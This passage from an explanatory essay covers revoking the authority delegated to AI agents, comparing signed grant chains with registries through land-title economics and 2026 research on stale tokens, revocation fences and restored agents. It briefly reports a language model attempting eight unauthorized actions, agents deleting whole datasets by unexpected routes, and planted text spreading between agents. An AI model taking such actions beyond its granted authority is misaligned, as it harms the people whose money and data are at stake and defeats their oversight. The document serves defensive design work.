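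VERA also lets a bank check the result without seeing the whole network. The proof includes a signed list of every grant that each removed agent had accepted, so an issuer can't hide Ben's grant to make the purchasing agent look unsupported. The software rejects forged revocations. With 2,000 agents, working out which agents to remove took about two milliseconds, and checking the proof took nearly half a second. A bank would check the proof once for each revocation, not for each payment.

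The rule assumes that one remaining grantor is enough. If the laboratory required both Ana and Ben to approve purchases, losing either approval should stop the purchasing agent, and VERA would need a different formula. The software must also apply the rule to each permission separately. If Ana's side had allowed $1,200 and Ben's only $100, the purchasing agent's limit should fall to $100 when Ana's side revokes its grant, not stay at $1,200.

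### Same permissions now, different answers later

To apply a rule like this, somebody has to know who granted what to whom. A list of what each agent may do now isn't enough, as Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove. They describe an agent that schedules an authorized data export. Before the export runs, the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager, which is also an agent. Whether the export should go ahead depends on which of these two worlds it is in:

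| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation has granted permission to | Agent 1 | Agent 1 and Agent 2 |
| Agent 1 has granted permission to | Agent 2 | Agent 2 |
| May Agent 2 export the data today? | Yes | Yes |
| May it do so after the organisation revokes Agent 1's grant? | No | Yes |

Today, each agent has the same permissions in both worlds, and a path of grants leads from the organisation to each agent and from Agent 1 to Agent 2. A system that stored only these facts would have to give the same answer in both worlds after the revocation, so it would be wrong in one of them.

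The number of possible worlds grows quickly. With N agents below the organisation, a single pattern of who can reach whom can hide at least this many situations that need different treatment later:

2^(N(N−1)/2)

For ten agents this is 2^45, or about 35 trillion. Suppose the organisation grants a permission to Agent 1, which grants it to Agent 2, and so on down to Agent 10. There are 45 possible shortcuts, such as a grant from Agent 3 straight to Agent 7, each of which may or may not exist. None of them changes who can reach whom, because the chain already connects everyone. But any of them could matter later. If people revoked every other grant to Agent 7, it would keep its permission only if the shortcut from Agent 3 existed.

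Storing these grants takes little memory. A system without revocation needs about N bits for each permission, one per agent to record whether it has the permission. Supporting revocation may raise this to about N² bits, because each of the N agents could have a grant from the organisation or from any of the other agents. For ten agents, that is an increase from 10 bits to 100, and for a thousand, from 125 bytes to 125 kilobytes. Allowing only one grantor per agent would reduce the requirement, but Agent 2 could no longer have the spare grant that protects it in World B.

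The problem identified in the proof affects registries that store only current permissions. A registry that also keeps its grant records can distinguish the two worlds and answer correctly in both. Choi and colleagues mention Vault, a product for managing passwords and other secrets, as existing software that tracks some of these dependencies. Revoking a token in Vault normally also revokes the tokens created from it.

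An authority registry therefore shouldn't copy the curtain principle from land registers, though this comparison is an inference.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could keep track of permissions. They wrote pairs of cases like Worlds A and B and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. Four models got between zero and two of 16 pairs right when they saw only extracts from the history of events, limited to 256 tokens (here, units of text). They got 15 or 16 right when they also received a trusted decision for each case.

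The second result mostly shows that models can use an answer they are given. A test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is more informative. The model got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from short extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical but had opposite correct answers, so no model could have reliably got both right.

Models also lost information when they kept their own notes. Two models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right from notes they had updated as events arrived, but 94 and 88 with an exact record of the grants. Software outside the model should therefore keep the record and enforce it. In one test with no such software in place, a model attempted eight unauthorized actions and all eight took effect. In a separate run it attempted eight again, and software that checked each action blocked them all.

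### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Even a perfect record doesn't help a bank that hasn't heard about a change. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the danger for an agent whose token stays valid until it expires:

unauthorized requests ≤ requests per second × token lifetime in seconds

Suppose someone revokes a grant just after the agent receives its token, and the agent keeps making requests until the token expires. At one request a second, roughly the pace of a busy person, it could make 300 unauthorized requests with a five-minute token and 3,600 with a one-hour token. At 100 requests a second, the figures are 30,000 and 360,000. These are worst cases, and the average is half as much if revocations are equally likely at any time during a token's life.

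Engineers can shorten the stale period in several ways. The table applies the same arithmetic to an agent making 100 requests a second. The intervals are examples, not recommendations.

| Method | Setting | Most unauthorized requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | One hour | 360,000 |
| Short-lived tokens | Five minutes | 30,000 |
| Status checks | The service reuses each answer for 30 seconds | 3,000 |
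| Heartbeats | The token stops working without a renewal every 10 seconds | 1,000 |
| Pushed notices | The notice takes effect after 5 seconds | 500 |
| Use limits | 50 uses per token | 50 |

**Short-lived tokens** expire without a revocation message, so they work even when the network is down. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to building a revocation system, and says that tokens for temporary sub-agents typically last minutes. Shorter lifetimes require more renewals, so an agent with five-minute tokens needs twelve an hour. South points out that long tasks may outlast their first token, so agents need a safe way to get another. The server should check the whole chain again at each renewal, because a short lifetime achieves very little if tokens are renewed automatically.

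Status checks are more current, but each one requires a lookup unless the service reuses an earlier answer. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed design for connecting agents, would label each result with its source, observation time, and freshness, so the bank could judge whether it was recent enough for the payment.

Heartbeats are regular renewals from whoever controls the agent. They differ from ordinary short-lived tokens mainly in that the permission ends when the renewals stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that heartbeats can limit how long authority survives after the controller disappears. However, a brief network failure could interrupt an agent's legitimate work.

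**Pushed notices** inform services of a revocation without requiring them to check for it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system that receives these notices through the OpenID Shared Signals standard. When the agent's identity provider revokes its access, the system destroys the agent's keys. A service that requires fresh proof of the key would then refuse the agent even if the service had missed the notice.

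Receiving a notice isn't the same as acting on it, however. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's software queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway, the software that lets agents use tools, starts refusing the old permission.
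6. No further action takes effect during a set period.

They tested this on 16 cloud computers with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked one receiver from passing notices to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the revocation looked successful from outside. But 112 of 225 later calls still took effect, compared with none when delivery worked normally. The failure occurred in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of computers.

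The researchers set the proportion in advance by choosing which gateways to isolate, so it doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. The result still shows that Ana's employer shouldn't treat "notice received" as proof that her agents have stopped.

**Use limits** restrict how many times a token can be used instead of how long it lasts. When the uses run out, the agent has to ask for a new token, and the server refuses if someone has revoked the grant. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 requests per time step got 6,000 unauthorized requests through with a 60-step token, but only 50 with a 50-use token. The formulas predict these results, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic.

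The use limit applies to each token, so four agents with 50 uses each could make 200 unauthorized requests. An agent that makes one request a day could keep using a revoked 50-use token for seven weeks, so the token should also have an expiry time. A $4 payment and a $400,000 payment each count as one use, so for Ana's payment agent, a running total that enforces the $400 limit matters more than the number of requests.

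Sensible systems will combine these methods. A pushed notice is usually quick, and expiry still works if the notice never arrives.

### Work already in progress

Suppose that at 12:35 the payment agent asks the bank to pay Alder $380 at 12:50, and the bank queues the payment. At 12:40, Ana revokes the planning agent's permission. Her employer shuts down the agents and cancels their tokens, but the payment is still queued. The bank will send the money unless it checks the payment agent's authority again at 12:50.

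Zhu and Wang describe a similar failure. A task leaves a message in a remote queue and a reservation with a service provider. The system in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the task's token and sees its program exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and use the reservation. They point out that MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, treat cancellation as a request for cooperation and don't guarantee that the work has stopped.

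Their solution works roughly like this:

1. **Retire the grant.** A permanent record marks it as ended, and the issuer stops creating new permissions under it.
2. **Put up fences.** Each service that can carry out a protected action records a barrier, after which it refuses anything that relies on the old grant.
3. **Account for earlier actions.** Each service lists what it accepted under the grant before its barrier.
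4. **Account for messages.** Every message in transit between services must end up accepted, refused or expired.
5. **Reach a verdict.** The system reports that the old grant can cause no new action, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success.

A payment that reaches the bank between the first two steps may still go through. The bank goes by its own log, honoring payments it accepted before the barrier and refusing any that arrive later. This resembles a race rule for deeds, though the comparison is an inference.

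The protocol also covers agents with several grantors. If Ben's grant independently allows the same work, the purchasing agent can continue, but only after the system formally switches the job to Ben's grant and records the change. Otherwise the agent could use Ben's permission as cover to finish a job that depended on Ana's.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, including one in which a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. Cancelling the task didn't stop the action in either of two runs, and retiring the grant without a fence didn't stop it in one run. Retiring the grant and adding a fence stopped it in both runs of that combination. The fence also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the revocation.

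These were small tests on local software, and the "actions" were harmless test records. They are good evidence that the service carrying out an action needs to make the final check, but they don't show that banks and other companies would build the necessary fences. If any service can't report what it has accepted, the system can't certify that the old grant is finished.

Revocation also can't undo a completed payment. Zhou and Zhang write that what it can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone. For Ana's $380 payment, the following responses seem sensible:

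| When Ana revokes, the payment is | The bank should |
|---|---|
| Not yet requested | Refuse it |
| In a queue | Check the grant again before paying, and refuse |
| Reserved but not sent | Cancel it, then release the money |
| Sent but unconfirmed | Find out what happened before releasing money or trying again |
| Complete | Leave it, and let Ana ask Alder for a refund |

Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a grant authorized each operation and keeping the operation's identifier the same when software retries it. The bank could then recognize a repeated request for the $380 and see that it was made under the grant Ana had revoked.

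Stopping immediately isn't always the safest choice. If an agent has moved half of the laboratory's records to a new database, leaving the rest behind may do more harm than letting it finish. Ana's employer could issue a new grant that covers only completing or reversing the move. That would be safer than letting the old grant continue, because the agent couldn't use the new one for anything else.

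If the employer restores the purchasing agent from a backup made at 11:50, before Ana revoked the permission, the agent will have its old token and no memory of the revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes treating every restored agent as a new one, even if its code is identical. The restored agent would need a new authorization, and it wouldn't regain revoked permissions or money that the old agent had already spent. The list of revocations has to be stored outside the agent's backup, or restoring the agent would erase the evidence that its permission had ended.

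## Choosing a chain, a registry or both

A signed chain may not show that a grant was recently withdrawn, and a registry can contain a false entry, so anyone deploying agents has to decide how much to rely on each. Economists have studied a similar choice for land in places where both systems operated side by side.

### What happened in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, let owners choose between deeds recording and Torrens registration from 1897 to 1996. It introduced registration because the fire of 1871 had destroyed nearly all its land records.

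Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2002), in *Title Systems and Land Values*, estimated that registration raised the value of undeveloped land there. In *A Question of Title* (2008), they studied developed property, using 2,363 commercial and industrial sales from 1986–87 and 1990–91, of which only 206 involved registered property.

Comparing average prices would be misleading because owners chose their system. If owners with doubtful titles were more likely to register, registered property might sell for less even if registration had made every parcel more valuable. The registered properties were also farther from central Chicago, at 14.2 miles on average against 10.2 for the others, and prices fell with distance.

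To deal with this self-selection, the economists first estimated each property's chance of being registered from its location, size and age, and whether more than five registered properties were within a mile. They then estimated prices from each property's features, this chance, and a correction for the owner's choice.

For commercial property, the estimated effect of registration was positive. Owners who had registered got more than they would have under recording, but many who hadn't would also have got more by registering, which the paper calls puzzling. For industrial property, the estimated effect was negative, yet registered and unregistered owners both seemed to be in the system that suited them. The published version, *A question of title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2011), reports more simply that registration raised values after correction for self-selection.

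The sizes of the 2008 estimates are hard to believe. Taken literally, they imply that registration would multiply the price of a commercial property by about eight and cut the price of an industrial one by about 90%. One likely reason is that the average property had only a 9% estimated chance of being registered, so comparing 0% with 100% required extrapolating a long way. The method also assumes that having registered neighbours affects a property's price only through the property's own registration. The paper is better evidence that owners sorted themselves between the systems than of how much registration was worth.

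Self-selection is less of a problem in north-east Italy, where some provinces use land registration because they belonged to Austria-Hungary until the First World War and kept its system afterwards. Arruñada, Grembi and Rizzolli, in *Recordation Vs Registration Assessing Land Titling in a Quasi-experimental Context*, treat this as a natural experiment and say it provides credible evidence that registration is superior. Austrian rule may have left other differences, though, such as better courts or offices, which could also affect how well land markets work.

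### Why the economists disagree

In the theory behind the 2008 paper, a successful claimant under deeds recording takes the property but pays the current owner for the buildings. Under registration, the current owner keeps everything and a public fund pays the claimant for the land. If both systems cost the same to use, registration always gives the higher property value. But transferring registered property in Cook County cost more, partly because the registration office was short of staff. The paper's equations then simplify to this:

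gain from registration = (θ²L − c) / (1 + θ)

Here θ is the chance of a successful claim, L is the value of the land without its buildings, after ordinary transaction costs, and c is the extra cost of using registration. Suppose L is $400,000 and c is $500. An owner who registers loses about $455 if the chance of a claim is 1%, but gains about $3,180 if it is 10%. The break-even point is about 3.5%, so only owners with riskier titles than that should register.

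Arruñada and Garoupa (2004), in *The Choice of Titling System in Land*, criticized earlier models by Miceli and various co-authors for ignoring differences in what the systems cost and how many losses they prevent, and for assuming that the current owner values the land more than the claimant does. The models also left out owners who use neither system. This omission matters because an expensive register may leave cheap land with no official protection. The invented figures below show how.

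| | No official filing | Deeds recording | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from rival claims | 5% of value | 2% of value | 1% of value |
| Cost of using the system | $0 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Total for a $20,000 plot | $1,000 | $700 | $1,200 |
| Total for a $200,000 plot | $10,000 | $4,300 | $3,000 |

If the state offered only registration, the owner of the $200,000 plot would register, but the owner of the $20,000 plot would not. Deeds recording would protect both. Arruñada and Garoupa conclude that registration is better only when the losses it avoids cover its higher cost, and that theory alone is unlikely to settle which system is more efficient. They also warn that a register with many errors can go bankrupt paying compensation, which they say happened to many American Torrens registers.

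By 2008, Miceli and colleagues had allowed for different costs, though they still assumed the same chance of a claim under both systems. The two sides' positions are therefore fairly similar. Arruñada and Garoupa seem right that the answer depends on the land and on how well the office works.

Their point about people who opt out probably applies to agents too, though this is an inference. If getting a proper grant takes Ana ten minutes, she may just give the agent her password. NIST similarly warns that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one.

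### Questions for a deployer

The same reasoning gives a rough test for adding a registry lookup to a signed chain:

(p₁ − p₂) × H > c

A lookup is worth making when (p₁ − p₂)H is greater than c, where p₁ and p₂ are the bank's chances of acting on bad authority without and with the lookup, H is the harm from one wrong action, and c is the cost of the lookup, including delay. If a lookup cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% and the harm is the full amount of the transaction, the lookup is worth $1.52 on a $380 payment but only 0.02 cents on a five-cent search.

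Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, so a deployer will usually have to rely on simpler questions. The table is inferred from the land evidence and from how the agent systems work.

| Question | A signed chain may be enough if | Add a registry lookup if |
|---|---|---|
| How many organisations are involved? | They share no registry they all trust | They trust the same registry |
| How long is the chain? | It has two or three links | It is long, or its branches merge |
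| How often do people withdraw permission? | Rarely, or tokens last only minutes | Often |
| How much harm could one wrong action do? | Little | A lot |
| Can somebody reverse the action? | Yes, cheaply | No, or only at great expense |
| Can the verifier get online? | Not always | Yes, reliably |

The answers may conflict. A payment between firms may call for a registry lookup because of the money involved, even though the firms share no registry. In such cases, harm and reversibility should usually count most. A verifier that can't get online should wait rather than rely on an old signature for an irreversible action.

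### Five links against one lookup

Suppose a chain has five links, and each is wrong once in 1,000 uses in a way that a signature check can't reveal, such as a stolen key or an unnoticed withdrawal. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad link is:

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

That is one request in 200. With ten links it would be about one in 100.

Now suppose the bank makes one registry lookup instead. Somebody withdraws the agent's permission once a day on average, but the agent keeps sending requests at a steady rate until the registry catches up. The share of requests that get an outdated answer depends on the stale period:

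| Stale period | Requests wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.03% |
| 5 minutes | 0.35% |
| 1 hour | 4.2% |

On these invented figures, the lookup has a lower error rate than the five-link chain if the registry records withdrawals within about seven minutes. With ten withdrawals a day, it would have to record them within about 43 seconds. The comparison slightly favors the registry because it leaves out entries that were wrong from the start. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong, the registry's error rate with a 30-second stale period would rise to about 0.13%.

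The links in a real chain often don't fail independently. One server may issue all five grants, the agents may run the same faulty software, or planted text may spread from one agent to the next. But if each link is still wrong only once in 1,000 uses, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong can't exceed 0.5%, however their failures are related. If all five always failed together, the chance would be 0.1%.

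A shared fault is dangerous because it can cause many errors at once. If failures were independent, a bank that handled 100,000 requests could expect about 500 bad ones, scattered among many customers. But if the failures came from a single shared fault, the bank might handle many such batches without trouble and then approve 100,000 bad requests in one day. A central registry has the same weakness.

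Attackers are an even bigger problem for the calculation, because they look for the weakest link. A low rate of accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack.

A bank using both methods would make less than one mistake in 500,000 requests, the result of multiplying the two error rates, only if the errors were independent and each method caught everything the other missed. If a thief had used Ana's account to make the root grant, for example, both methods could approve the payment.

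### A combined design

A sensible design for consequential actions would combine four parts, most of which existing proposals already include in some form:

1. **Signed links.** Every grantor signs its grant, and the verifier follows the chain before doing anything else. This costs little and shows who agreed to what.
2. **A status check at the moment of use.** Just before acting, the verifier asks whether every grant in the chain is still in force and whether the human at the start still has the underlying right.
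3. **A shared count.** A ledger reserves money for each payment that draws on a shared budget.
4. **A retained history.** The registry keeps old grants and withdrawals, which it needs to work out the effect of later revocations. The verifier keeps the chain, the status answer and the result, so that somebody can correct mistakes later.

The verifier should act only if the chain and the registry agree that the agent has permission. It should refuse if the signatures are valid but the registry shows a withdrawal, or if the registry shows a permission that no signed grant supports. Requiring both checks leads to more mistaken refusals. If each check wrongly blocks one genuine request in 500, together they will block about one in 250.

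The verifier may not need to see the whole chain. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a "person server" that represents the user, approves each agent's access, and keeps the history. Earlier versions also listed the previous agents in the token. Hardt dropped the list because a service can already identify its caller and can't evaluate agents further up the chain, with which it has no relationship. The list also revealed to the service which tools the person was using.

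This arrangement would protect Ana's privacy, but her bank would have to trust the person server about everything that happened before the payment agent's request. For a large payment, the bank might reasonably want to see the signed grants as well.

Hardt also disagrees with narrowing as a general rule. A flight-booking service may need a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly. If each service could use only the permissions it received from the one before, the booking would fail. Hardt would have the person server judge each step instead. The booking service could also be seen as drawing authority from both the traveller's request and its own contract with the processor. Narrowing could then apply to each source separately, though this is an inference and not part of the protocol.

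AAuth sends revocation notices down the chain, but a service that misses one may keep accepting a token until it expires. Tokens that give access on a person's behalf can last up to an hour, and an agent's own identity token can last up to 24 hours. Hardt advises shorter-lived tokens where access must end immediately. A bank accepting one-hour tokens would also want a live status check.

### Three cases

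The table applies the combined design to three requests from agents at Ana's laboratory.

| | Read an internal stock list | Pay Alder $380 | Delete an experiment's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed links | The employer's server vouches for the chain | Every grantor signs | Every grantor signs |
| Status check | Reuse an answer for up to five minutes | Live | Live, with a new confirmation from an entitled human |
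| Shared count | None | Reserve $380 | Limit the number of files |
| If the registry is down | Allow it until the token expires | Hold the payment | Refuse |
| History | Ordinary logs | Grants, status answer and payment record | The same, plus a recoverable copy of the data |

**Reading the stock list** doesn't justify the full design. One organisation controls the agents, the list and the registry, so it gains little from collecting separate signatures. If Ana withdraws permission, an agent might keep reading for five more minutes, but it would learn only how many gloves are left. The choice depends on the harm a request could do, so even a read request would justify the full design if the list contained patients' names.

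**Paying Alder** needs all four parts because the payment goes from one organisation to another and draws on a shared budget. If something still goes wrong, Alder might accept a return, and the records help settle who should bear any remaining loss.

**Deleting the data** is the hardest case because good records can't restore the data. NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets by taking unexpected routes to a goal. The human who confirms the deletion should therefore see exactly which files the service is about to erase.

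Better still, the service could hide the data for 30 days before erasing it, so that the deletion could be reversed during that time. This would probably help more than requiring another signature, but it isn't always possible, for example if the law requires immediate erasure.

### What is available in late 2026

A deployer can already build most of this design within one organisation. Besides OAuth 2.0, NIST points to established standards such as SPIFFE, which gives each program its own identity, and DPoP, which makes whoever presents a token prove possession of a key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which it produced with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens, according to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance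 for federal cloud systems*.

The parts that would work between organisations are less mature:

| Part of the design | What a deployer can use now | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 | A common way to identify agents and sub-agents across firms |
| Signed links | Custom software, by agreement between firms | Standard records of who granted what, with limits at each step |
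| Status check | Token introspection | A check that covers every grant in a chain |
| Shared count | The organisation's own ledger | A budget ledger that several firms can use |
| History | The organisation's own logs | A shared format for tracing and correcting chains |

Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are both named AAuth. Hardt's is a new protocol. Its latest draft, dated 25 September 2026, is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it. Flanagan says the protocol is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

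The other AAuth (Rosenberg and White, 2025) would extend OAuth for agents that people reach by phone or text message, where the usual login screens don't work. Rosenberg and White last revised the draft in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026. A deployer who reads that a product "supports AAuth" should ask which one.

AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) takes a different approach, applying existing standards to agents instead of defining a new protocol. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this and identifies the gaps. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of AIMS's creators argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The 2026 text began as an individual draft, and WIMSE, an IETF working group on software identity, has since adopted it.

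This seems mostly right inside a single firm, but too optimistic for Ana's bank. Some of the pieces AIMS would assemble are unfinished. In mid-2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* still listed the working group's basic architecture and identifier format as drafts. Hardt adds that SPIFFE and WIMSE work within one enterprise's trust domain, which doesn't help an agent that has to deal with another organisation.

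Even what an agent's identity means is still unsettled. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at a recent IETF meeting about whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan adds that a service may be able to confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it, and worries that traceable chains could let companies connect a person's activities across many services.

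NIST's project is also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until April. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In October, NIST followed with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications. The project will start with agents inside enterprises, so it may not help much with payments between firms at first.

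For now, Ana's employer and the bank would need their own agreement. It should state which keys and registries they trust, which limits each grant must record, how long information may be out of date, and who pays when a check fails. They could start with small refundable payments and keep asking a human to approve the rest.
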